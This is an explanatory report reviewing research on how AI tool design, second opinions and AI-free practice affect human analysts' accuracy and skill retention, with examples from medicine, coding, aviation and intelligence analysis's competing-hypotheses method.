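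*From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with 70 clinicians, tested a looser way of combining answers. The clinician and an AI each assessed a case, and the AI then summarised where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians were right 85 percent of the time when the AI gave its opinion first and 82 percent when the clinician did, a difference that was not statistically significant. Clinicians with their usual resources were right 75 percent of the time, and the AI alone was right 90 percent of the time. Because the AI's commentary could sway the clinician, the trial does not test combination by a fixed rule.

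None of these studies covers analysts who have to frame a question, choose a method and write an assessment. An organisation could still break such work into smaller questions and use the tree for those whose answers can be checked, such as whether a company will default within a year. For a judgement call, such as how to measure the farming cooperative's productivity, a tie-breaker only adds another preference. The board would learn more from seeing both estimates and the reasons for each.

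## Can the way a tool presents its answer protect the analyst's judgement?

Tie-breakers and committees take extra staff time, and many organisations can spare only one analyst per case. These organisations can still choose what the analyst sees. A tool can show an answer alone, add reasons or a confidence score, present evidence without a verdict, or offer no help on some cases. Researchers have tested all of these options, mostly with members of the public and questions with known answers.

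### Explanations

A good explanation should make people more likely to accept a right answer and less likely to accept a wrong one. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 American adults answered factual questions that most people in a pilot had got wrong. They saw a chatbot's answer on its own, with an explanation, with links to sources, or with both.

| Shown with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
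|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

Explanations raised participants' agreement with right and wrong answers. Without sources, participants rated the justification for both right and wrong answers at about 5.5 out of 7. Sources alone protected better against wrong answers, although participants opened them only 28 percent of the time. Adding an explanation to the sources removed most of that protection.

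People were less likely, however, to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted it. One wrong answer was that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the explanation gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found a larger benefit on logic questions from the American law school entrance test. Participants saw ChatGPT-5's answers to ten questions, and six of the answers were right. With the answers alone, participants accepted 63 percent of the right ones and corrected 28 percent of the wrong ones. When the model's explanations were included, they accepted 89 percent and corrected 48 percent. Their overall score with explanations was 72.5 percent, compared with 60 percent for the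 AI.

On visual puzzles, by contrast, people who saw a language model's explanations corrected 16 percent of its errors. This was the lowest rate of any display, though the differences between displays could be due to chance. In a separate experiment with 27 people, explanations of the puzzles made people more confident but not more accurate.

A likely reason for the contrast is that readers can check a verbal argument against the question line by line, but can't easily check a description of a visual pattern. The logic result needs replicating, since each group had only 20 people. The paper also prints identical test statistics for error correction and overall accuracy, so one set is probably wrong.

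Explanations can help professionals too. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* describes an experiment by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists looked for lung lesions on chest X-rays. They were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the tool highlighted the areas behind its answer than when it gave only the answer. Across medicine, however, the review *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* found that explanations had less consistent effects than two other factors, clinicians' attitudes to AI and whether the AI was right.

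Explanations therefore seem most useful when analysts can check them, for instance against a quoted passage or a calculation. They offer less protection on judgement calls like those in the farming trial, where an agent can give sound reasons for either option.

### Stated confidence

A confidence score may not be enough to show analysts which answers to check. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) note that people often struggle to decide when to trust a prediction from its stated confidence alone. They cite research suggesting that AI advice is more useful when its confidence is in line with people's confidence in their own predictions.

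Cohen and colleagues tested a display that showed the AI's probability for every possible answer. On the visual puzzles, people who saw it corrected 38 percent of the AI's errors, the highest rate of any group. On the logic questions, the display did not help. People scored 47.0 percent with it and 48.5 percent without it.

A simple rule for using the same probabilities would have done better than people did, raising accuracy from 60.5 to 69.5 percent. The rule was to accept the AI's answer to a puzzle if the AI clearly favoured one, and otherwise to keep the person's answer. Cohen and colleagues calculated the figure from answers they had already collected, so the gain might be smaller with new participants.

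### Evidence instead of a recommendation

*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) contrasts tools that "recommend and defend" one answer with tools that give evidence for and against several. Researchers call the first design recommendation-driven and the second hypothesis-driven. For an intelligence analyst studying a troop movement, a hypothesis-driven tool might list the reports that fit an exercise and those that fit an attack, without choosing between the two explanations.

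Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, compared the two designs with 290 adults in the UK. Participants looked at sets of 16 words and judged whether a particular theme was present, despite misleading words. They did ten puzzles with feedback and then ten without. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of five groups:

- no AI;
- a yes-or-no recommendation;
- a recommendation with an explanation and signs of uncertainty;
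- a recommendation with a way to explore other interpretations;
- evidence and signs of uncertainty, without a recommendation.

The AI material came from GPT-4, and the researchers set its accuracy at 70 percent.

The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy. Benk and Miller used signal detection theory, which Berger and colleagues had applied to AI advice, to see whether the groups made different kinds of errors. The method measures sensitivity (d′), which is how well someone can tell a real theme from a false one, and the threshold (c), which is how much evidence they need before they say yes.

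Accuracy can hide a change in threshold. In an invented example, two forensic analysts each examine 200 files, half of which belong to a suspect. A hit is correctly identifying one of the suspect's files, and a false alarm is attributing someone else's file to the suspect.

| | Hits, out of 100 | False alarms, out of 100 | Correct decisions, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict analyst (c = 0.3) | 67 | 15 | 152 |
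| Lenient analyst (c = −0.3) | 85 | 33 | 152 |

Both analysts have a sensitivity of 1.5 and are right 76 percent of the time, so a manager who tracked only accuracy would see no difference between them. The lenient one finds 18 more of the suspect's files but also wrongly attributes 18 more of other people's files to the suspect.

In the experiment, recommendations made people more lenient. Compared with no AI, a recommendation lowered the threshold by 0.19 on its own, 0.21 with a way to explore alternatives and 0.34 with an explanation. People who saw evidence without a recommendation had a threshold only 0.09 lower, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their thresholds were no different. Benk and Miller conclude that expertise does not protect against the shift, although none of their participants took part as professionals.

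The shift, which the paper calls a "hidden bias", may have been an improvement. Without AI, people's estimated threshold for saying yes was 1.16, far stricter than the neutral value of 0, so they were missing many real themes. For someone with a sensitivity of 1, lowering the threshold from 1.16 to 0.82 would raise hits from 25 to 37 per 100 real themes, and false alarms from 5 to 9 per 100 absent ones. That is worthwhile if a yes means taking a second look at a possible attack, but perhaps not if it means an arrest.

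The advantage of evidence alone over a bare recommendation is also uncertain. The two groups' thresholds differed by only 0.10, which could be due to chance, judging by the reported standard errors. The gap between evidence alone and a recommendation with an explanation was 0.25, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

A language model can also argue against the user's view. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025) describes systems in which a model plays devil's advocate, and others in which the person and the AI each state a view and then discuss their differences. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a model played devil's advocate in group decisions. One junior member felt less alone in disagreeing, but participants described the effect on decisions as subtle. Another participant thought it was better to decide without the AI and save energy if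 the outcome was the same.

### Second opinions

A second opinion can make people doubt an AI even when the AI is right. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, asked American online workers whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. An AI classified each review and got 15 right. Some participants also saw another worker's answer.

When this second adviser usually agreed with the AI, participants accepted the AI's wrong answers 12 percentage points less often but rejected its right answers 6.1 points more often. The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so these changes would lower accuracy by about 1.6 points (0.25 × 12 − 0.75 × 6.1), although the researchers found no significant change in accuracy. At these rates, second opinions would improve accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than a third of the time.

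More accurate advisers might help more. The agreement rates that Lu and colleagues report imply that advisers who usually agreed with the AI were right about 72 percent of the time, while those who seldom agreed with it were right about 42 percent of the time, which is worse than chance. In a second experiment, the effects were similar when the researchers attributed the same opinions to another AI.

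In a third experiment, participants could choose when to see a second opinion, but only 34 to 39 percent ever asked for one. Those who asked, and whose adviser usually agreed with the AI, accepted 47 percent of wrong answers, compared with 61 percent for similar people without that option. They did not reject significantly more right answers. The comparison covers only 31 matched pairs of people, and those who choose to ask may be more careful in ways that matching by age, education and similar traits does not capture.

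### Withholding the answer

Ideally, a tool would show its answer only when that would help. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues built a system that adjusts how much it shows in each case (*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, 2024). Harvard's engineering school says the research has since appeared in a journal.

Participants chose the better of two exercise plans for a fictional person. For each question, the system could show nothing, only an explanation, or a recommendation with an explanation, or it could offer a button that revealed both. The system's choice depended on the question, the participant's earlier answers and their need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. The researchers trained the system on data from 142 earlier participants using reinforcement learning, a method that finds which actions lead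 to the best results.

In experiments with 316 and 964 people, participants were more accurate with the version of the tool trained for accuracy than when they always saw a recommendation and an explanation. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), another version of the paper, reports that in the larger experiment, people low in need for cognition were right 77 percent of the time with that tool, compared with 73 percent for the AI alone.

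The improvement came mainly from withholding help when the AI was wrong, which an ordinary tool could not do so reliably. The researchers had based the system's measure of the AI's uncertainty on whether each answer was right, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. There were only two plans to choose from, so a system that knew when the AI was wrong could recommend the other plan and always be right.

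A real tool would have to use the AI's own confidence to decide which answers to hide, so it would hide some right answers and show some wrong ones. In the earlier experiment with statements from Wikipedia, hiding GPT-4o's estimates on uncertain statements did not improve accuracy. A tool could also delay its answer, but the meal experiment gives no clear estimate of the effect of its 30-second wait.

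Hiding only the recommendation can make overreliance worse. In the larger exercise experiment, people low in need for cognition learned more from explanations alone than from explanations with recommendations, but they also followed more of the AI's errors. When the AI was wrong, its explanations contained true but irrelevant facts, so a tool's evidence can mislead an analyst even without a recommendation.

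### Requiring a correction

An organisation might require reviewers to supply the right answer whenever they reject the AI's, which makes rejection more work than acceptance. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested this requirement with 2,784 people who checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports.

People who had to correct the figures they marked as wrong missed more errors than people who only had to mark them, but they also rejected fewer correct figures. Overall, they were right 68 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for the other group. This difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics and the time they took. The paper's abstract emphasises the missed errors, but requiring corrections did not reduce overall accuracy.

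A rule that discourages needless rejections might help with a more accurate AI. Four of the seven AI figures that counted towards the results were wrong. If only one in 20 were wrong, needless rejections would matter much more. The high error rate also affects the finding that people who were sceptical of AI were more accurate, because scepticism is more useful when most of the AI's answers are wrong.

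Participants caught 82 percent of mistyped figures, but only 31 percent of errors that took an understanding of the reporting rules to recognise. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference. Many probably lacked the knowledge to spot the harder errors, and changing the form would not have given it to them.

### Who accepts the extra effort

Displays that make people think can slow them down. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people took an average of 48.5 seconds per puzzle when they saw evidence without a recommendation, and 28.9 seconds when they saw only a recommendation. For someone making 200 similar decisions a day, the difference would add up to about 65 minutes.

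Users may also dislike the effort, as they did in the meal experiment. In the smaller exercise experiment, however, people low in need for cognition who learned more also enjoyed the task more.

Optional help may mostly benefit people who already like to think things through. When the exercise tool offered a button to reveal the AI's suggestion, people high in need for cognition pressed it 52 percent of the time. Those low in it pressed it only 21 percent of the time, so they usually didn't see the suggestion.

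Weak evidence suggests a similar divide among professionals. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) tested a tool that let clinicians explore a patient's history alongside the AI's risk prediction. Accuracy rose from 56 to 80 percent for five senior clinicians and fell from 73 to 60 percent for three junior ones. The senior clinicians also explored the records more actively. Neither change in accuracy was statistically significant, and with eight people the pattern could easily be due to chance.

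An organisation could use the slower displays only where mistakes are expensive, such as in an assessment that could lead to an arrest.

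## Does scheduling work without AI keep analysts able to judge for themselves?

Tie-breaks, second opinions and carefully designed displays all depend on people who can still do the task without AI. Some employers fear that constant use of AI will leave them without such people. One proposed remedy is to schedule regular AI-free work. Its supporters argue that using AI erodes unaided skill and that regular practice without AI prevents this. Researchers have found conflicting evidence about whether skills erode, and have barely tested whether regular practice protects them.

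### A drop in detection at four Polish clinics

The best-known evidence that professionals lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI tool in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the doctor's screen. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before the tool was introduced, and in 22.4 percent of the 648 they did without AI in the three months after. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

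The 95 percent interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes that winter. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme, and the clinics used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, though the second figure includes those done with AI.

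Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggests this heavier workload might explain the fall. But the suspension had also freed some of the clinics' time, so the total workload may have risen less than those numbers imply.

A change in the patients is harder to rule out. Budzyń and colleagues still found a decline after adjusting for age and sex, but the reason for the examination was not recorded in 37 percent of cases. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of the later examinations, a lower rate than before AI was introduced. Either they were searching less carefully with or without the tool, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find.

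The results also varied between clinics. Detection fell by 12 percentage points at the clinic with the highest starting rate (39.7 percent) and by less than 1 point at the clinic with the lowest (21.7 percent). A clinic's detection rate will tend to fall after three unusually good months, whatever the clinic does next. Doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, though these are too rare for a precise comparison.

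### No decline in Norway or Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
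|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's unaided detection rate changed significantly between the first and last phases. A moderate decline is still possible, since the 95 percent interval for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28 to about 23 percent. The inexperienced doctors gained more than a year of practice during the trial, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

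When researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that the decline may be temporary. Doctors who are used to seeing marks on the screen may search less actively, then return to their old habits once the tool is removed. Both teams cite an eye-tracking experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled less when they used AI. If the Polish doctors had become less attentive but kept their skill, more practice might not be the right remedy.

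A Japanese hospital had AI in half of its examination rooms for three years. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) found no decline in detection rates in the rooms without AI, and doctors who had started with high rates improved. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this reassuring but notes that the study covered a single hospital and that its authors included developers of the AI system.

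The evidence is clearer that people forget skills they haven't used for a long time. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a 2018 study of accountants who had relied on an automated system (not AI) for more than a decade. When their employer took the system away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

Surveys mostly record what people believe about their own or their colleagues' skills. According to The News International's *Is AI deskilling you?* (2026), half of the more than 70 senior executives Boston Consulting Group surveyed said critical skills were eroding in their organisations. A 2025 survey of 319 knowledge workers by Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University found that those with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking when they used it. This survey relied on people's own reports of their effort and didn't test how well they could reason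 alone. No AI Fridays, a campaign for a weekly day without AI in software teams, nevertheless cites it as evidence that AI harms critical thinking.

### Skills that people never learn

An experienced analyst may lose a skill through disuse, but a junior one may never acquire it. Researchers can't measure a learner's decline from an earlier level of skill, so they have to compare people who learn with AI to similar people who learn without it.

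Anthropic ran an experiment with 52 software engineers, most of them junior, who were learning an unfamiliar programming library. Half could use an AI assistant for a 35-minute coding task, and everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the others 67 percent. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people need to check an AI's work. The AI group finished the task about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

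How the engineers used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal:

| Use of AI | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% |
| Delegated all the coding | 4 | 39% |
| Started with a few questions, then delegated | 4 | 35% |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 24% |

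These groups are tiny, and the engineers chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may already have been more motivated or more able. The quiz also came minutes after the task, so it cannot show what anyone remembered a month later.

Other experiments suggest a similar pattern. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes one by Contractor and Reyes in which 211 people took a supervised test without an AI assistant. Those who had studied with one scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than the others, and most of the gain lasted a week. People who had asked the assistant for explanations gained the most, while those who had used it to generate text lost their advantage when they could no longer use it. In another experiment, by Barcaui, people who had studied with unrestricted access to a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than others on a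 surprise test 45 days later.

Some of the harm in short experiments may be a loss of persistence. In the first experiment of *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people solved 12 fraction problems, some with GPT-5 available and some without, and then tried three more alone. Those who had used AI did worse and gave up more readily. They are very unlikely to have forgotten how fractions work in that time, and more likely had missed out on practice or become less willing to struggle.

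Scheduled hours without AI may matter less than how much thinking analysts do for themselves. In a logic-puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people's later unaided performance was more closely associated with how much they reasoned independently than with how often they asked for help. If that holds at work, an analyst who questions the AI's answers all week may keep more skill than one who copies them for four days and works alone on Friday.

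### An untested remedy

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned professionals to AI-free days or cases and compared them with colleagues who could always use AI. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Lenharo in 2026 that there was "no established solution against deskilling right now".

The Polish clinics unintentionally came close to testing scheduled work without AI. They switched the AI off on certain dates because a randomised trial was under way, and 47 percent of the later examinations in the study took place without it. A weekly AI-free day would provide far less practice. Detection still fell within three months, so if AI caused the fall, working without it almost half the time did not prevent it. The fall may have had another cause, in which case the study gives no evidence of skill loss.

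Doctors at the Japanese hospital had a similar mix of work with and without AI, and the study found no decline in their skills. It can't show whether the rooms without AI were the reason, because it had no group of doctors who used AI for every patient, and those doctors might have kept their skills too.

Many people nevertheless recommend scheduling work without AI. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call for scheduled "AI-off practice", in routine work or in simulation, in their letter about the Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. A letter published alongside it recommends AI-free sessions for trainees. According to Лубнина (2026), in *«Опасаются за развитие молодых сотрудников»*, partners at Boston Consulting Group advise companies to hold AI-free days, which they compare to school tests without a calculator.

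Few employers seem to have acted on such advice. The News International reports that only one company in ten has a plan for dealing with skill loss. The No AI Fridays website, which is partly a joke, lists one adopter, the software project htmx, whose chief executive wrote the page. Лубнина reports that Dropbox is considering memory exercises, attention training and puzzles for its staff. Working on a case without AI seems a better way for credit analysts to maintain their skill, because puzzles don't give them practice in credit analysis.

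### What pilots do

Airlines have faced this problem for longer. Nearly thirty years ago, American Airlines captain Warren Vanderburgh worried that pilots were losing the ability to fly by hand (Schooling, 2026, *Who's Flying the Plane?*). In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to give pilots opportunities to fly manually, for example when their workload was low.

Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, tested 126 airline pilots in a simulator and found that those with more recent practice flew better by hand. In their reply to letters about the Polish study, Budzyń and colleagues cite this research as a parallel to their own result.

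But mental skills may be more at risk than manual control. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could mostly still scan their instruments and control the aircraft, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as tracking their position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. An analyst's work is much closer to those mental tasks than to controlling an aircraft.

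Neither experiment assigned some pilots to fly by hand regularly, so aviation is a reasonable precedent for AI-free work but doesn't prove that a particular schedule works. Airlines also use simulators, where mistakes harm nobody. The equivalent for analysts would be past cases with known outcomes, such as old loan applications or declassified intelligence reports.

### Which skills are worth keeping?

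Some skills can be lost without causing a problem. Van de Sande and colleagues describe what happened in Poland as "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably spots growths, a doctor can focus less on spotting them and more on exposing the whole bowel lining or deciding what to do next. They consider this unsafe only if an institution fails to preserve the abilities it needs when the AI is unavailable or misleading. Gartner's *How to Manage Skills Atrophy as a Business Risk* similarly advises heads of HR to decide which skills to let go and which to protect.

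Few offices suffer when their staff forget long division, because a calculator almost never gives a wrong answer to the sum someone enters. An AI's summary of twenty intelligence reports, however, may leave out the one that matters. An intelligence service would therefore want its analysts to remain able to weigh conflicting sources, though it could safely let them forget how to format a source list.

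Analysts who hand routine tasks to AI may find it hard to keep the judgement they developed by doing them. Tapani Rinta-Kahila, who led the research on accountants, told Lenharo that future programmers without hands-on experience may not understand the foundations of coding well. A junior analyst who never reads raw reports might likewise not learn what a good summary should contain. This reason for doing some routine work without AI applies more to juniors than to seniors, who have already learned from such work. Juniors would also have their own reasoning to discuss with a supervisor, which may matter to intelligence services that fear a loss of mentoring.

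### Choosing and scoring the cases

An employer can schedule AI-free work at fixed times or for randomly chosen cases. Turning the tool off for everyone on Fridays is easy, and a full day without it may help analysts return to their old ways of working, but they can leave their hardest cases until Monday. If a computer selects cases at random as they arrive, and analysts cannot swap them, the AI-free cases will on average be as difficult as the others. The employer can then compare the two sets to see how much the AI improves accuracy.

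AI-free cases can also be used to monitor unaided skill. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend auditing performance with and without AI as separate indicators. Measuring unaided performance reliably takes more cases than managers might expect. Suppose an analyst is right 80 percent of the time and does 25 AI-free cases in a quarter. The 95 percent margin of error is about 16 percentage points, so a score of 68 percent could easily be due to chance. Pooling results from 20 such analysts gives 500 cases and a margin of about 3.5 points, which is enough to detect a serious decline across a department but not in one person. The employer should start these audits before it introduces the AI so that it has a baseline.

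Judgement calls have no single right answer, so an employer can't track analysts' accuracy on them. It could instead ask analysts to plan an occasional analysis without AI, and have a reviewer check whether they identified the main defensible options. In the farming trial, analysts would have needed to notice that they could weight all farms equally or weight them by production.

Another approach is to keep one stage of every task free of AI. According to Лубнина, the entrepreneur Ryan Deiss proposes a "10-80-10" rule, in which people do a little thinking first, AI does most of the work, and people then evaluate the result. Like judging a case before consulting AI, the opening stage gives people some practice on every case, but nobody has shown that this small amount maintains a skill. Tools could also encourage people to do more of the thinking themselves. *Designing Against Deskilling*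 (2026) reports that feedback meant to make people reflect on their own thinking led them to hand less of it over to an AI assistant.

### The cost of working without AI

If AI improves the work, scheduling cases without it means worse results in those cases. Sánchez cites a randomised trial in which AI raised adenoma detection from 40.4 to 54.8 percent. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection* reports a smaller difference in routine practice, where doctors found adenomas in 29.5 percent of examinations with AI and 27.3 percent without it. A clinic that did one examination in five without AI would miss adenomas in about 4 more patients per 1,000 at the smaller difference, and in about 29 more at the larger one.

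The harm also depends on what people miss. In routine practice, AI mainly helped doctors find very small adenomas and made no significant difference to finding advanced ones. The letter *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026) reports that doctors in the Japanese hospital found invasive cancer more than twice as often without AI as with it. The letter suggests that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. However, the hospital did not randomly assign patients, so the two groups might have differed in ways the researchers' matching did not capture.

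Working without AI may reduce performance most among the people who most need the practice. In Norway, AI helped inexperienced doctors but not experienced ones. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* also found a benefit for less experienced doctors across five trials with 3,158 patients, but none of the trials established how well those doctors would later perform alone. This difference by experience may not be universal. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports a study of over 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals that found gains regardless of skill.

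The drawbacks could be much greater for analysts. In the farming trial, analyses done without AI took longer and were far more often seriously flawed. At those rates, doing one analysis in ten without AI would add about five seriously flawed reports and about four hours of work per 100 reports.

An employer could catch most of the extra errors by having a colleague or the AI check each report written without AI before anyone acts on it. The analyst's original answer would still show how well they work alone, although people who expect a check might take less care. Analysts could instead practise on past cases, where mistakes wouldn't affect any decisions, but this takes time away from current work.

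### A trial that would answer the question

An employer with 200 analysts could randomly divide them into two groups, one using AI for every case and the other doing a random fifth of its cases without it. Before the trial and again after a year, everyone would judge 40 unfamiliar past cases alone. If the average score is 80 percent and analysts' true abilities vary with a standard deviation of about 8 points, the trial would have roughly an 80 percent chance of detecting a 4-point difference between the groups.

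The test at the start is essential because it shows whether each group's scores have declined. If both groups score as well after a year as they did before, there was no decline for the AI-free cases to prevent. If only the group with constant AI declines, the schedule probably protected the other group. If both decline equally, either doing a fifth of cases without AI was not enough, or this kind of practice does not work.

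Everyone could then work without AI for two weeks and take another test. If scores recovered quickly, that would suggest people had stopped paying attention but kept their skill, which might also explain why the Polish and Norwegian results differ. Another test, with errors planted in the AI's output, would show whether the AI-free group had become better at catching mistakes, which is what most employers want unaided skill for.

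Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each person experiences both conditions in turn. These need fewer people than trials with separate groups, but any skill lost in the first half could carry over into the second and distort the comparison. Separate groups are therefore safer when the effect might last.

Junior analysts need their own trial, in which some use AI from their first day and others start after six months of unaided work. Both groups would probably improve over the year even if early access to AI slowed learning, so the employer would have to compare the two groups' scores to detect any harm.

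## Do the debiasing practices of intelligence analysis work, and do they carry over to AI?

Intelligence services taught analysts methods for questioning their own first conclusions long before they had AI assistants. Many proposals for protecting analysts from AI's influence rely on the same methods, so it matters whether those methods worked.

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, developed several of the debiasing practices used in intelligence analysis. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), he applied the research of Tversky, Kahneman and other psychologists to intelligence work. Heuer believed that analysts often accepted a hypothesis because some evidence supported it, and then kept believing it after that evidence was discredited. This is a form of confirmation bias, the tendency to seek or favour evidence for what one already believes.

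These techniques were optional for analysts until the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the false assessment of Iraq's weapons. Reforms in the United States and Britain then made them a standard part of analysts' training. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, say the prevailing belief is that the techniques probably help and almost certainly do no harm.

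### A worked matrix

Heuer's best-known technique is the analysis of competing hypotheses, or ACH. Suppose satellite images show a neighbouring country's tanks gathering near the border. An analyst thinks of three explanations: an exercise, a planned attack, and a bluff to win concessions in negotiations. The analyst lists these as columns and the evidence as rows, then rates how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent).

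| Evidence | Exercise | Attack | Bluff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks gather near the border | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Field hospitals receive blood supplies | −2 | +2 | −1 |
| Troops receive live ammunition | −1 | +2 | 0 |
| The army has not called up reservists | +1 | −2 | 0 |
| Total of the negative ratings | −3 | −2 | −1 |

The tanks fit all three explanations equally well, so the analyst removes that row. The analyst then adds up only the negative ratings and ranks the explanation with the total closest to zero as the most likely, which here is a bluff. Finally, the analyst checks how much the ranking depends on any one report and lists future events that would change it. If the report about blood supplies were false, the totals would be −1 for an exercise, −2 for an attack and 0 for a bluff. A bluff would still rank first, but an exercise would move ahead of an attack.

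Ignoring the positive ratings is meant to stop analysts from gathering support for a favourite explanation. But it also gives an advantage to explanations that predict very little, such as a bluff, which is compatible with almost anything. If the analyst added up every rating in the three remaining rows, an attack would come first with +2, ahead of a bluff with −1 and an exercise with −2.

Unlike Bayes' theorem, ACH also has no step for considering how common each explanation was to begin with. The next table gives invented probabilities of seeing each report if a given explanation were true. We assume the reports are otherwise unrelated.

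| | Exercise | Attack | Bluff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood supplies | 5% | 90% | 20% |
| Live ammunition | 30% | 90% | 50% |
| No call-up of reservists | 90% | 20% | 50% |
| Result if all three explanations start out equally likely | 6% | 72% | 22% |
| Result if they start at 90%, 3% and 7% | 59% | 24% | 17% |

If most such build-ups in the past were exercises, this one probably is too, although the chance of an attack has risen from 3 to 24 percent. A minister would want to know both, but the ACH matrix shows neither, and its top-ranked explanation is fairly unlikely under both calculations.

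### Fifty British analysts

*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports a randomised trial with 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation, who had an average of 14 months' experience as analysts. Half had just taken a half-day course in the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) and had to use it. The others used whatever approach they liked and took the course afterwards.

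The analysts had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population, 12 of the man's characteristics (such as which languages he spoke), and how common each characteristic was in each tribe. By Bayes' theorem, the most likely tribe had a probability of 46 percent.

| | ACH | No set technique |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all the relevant evidence | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
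| Considered how well the evidence separated the hypotheses | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked how far the conclusion depended on key evidence | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

ACH made the analysts more thorough without making them more accurate. It may have drawn their attention away from the population shares, which have no place in the matrix. The analysts also had less bias to remove than Heuer expected. Of the 20 analysts in the comparison group whose approach the researchers could classify, only four relied solely on supporting evidence.

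Afterwards, everyone estimated the probability of each of the four tribes. Each person's estimates should have added up to 100 percent, but the totals averaged 177 percent in the ACH group and 154 percent in the other. The average error per estimate was 26 percentage points with ACH and 21 without it. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the trial does not show that ACH did harm. It does make a large benefit unlikely, since the 95 percent interval for ACH's effect on error runs from a 2-point reduction to an 11-point increase.

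A defender of ACH could reply that the analysts did not use it properly. The method requires analysts to count only the inconsistent evidence, but only five of the 25 did so, and 19 weighed evidence on both sides. The trial therefore tested ACH as new analysts practise it after half a day's training. That is still useful to know, because their employer would otherwise have assumed they were following the method.

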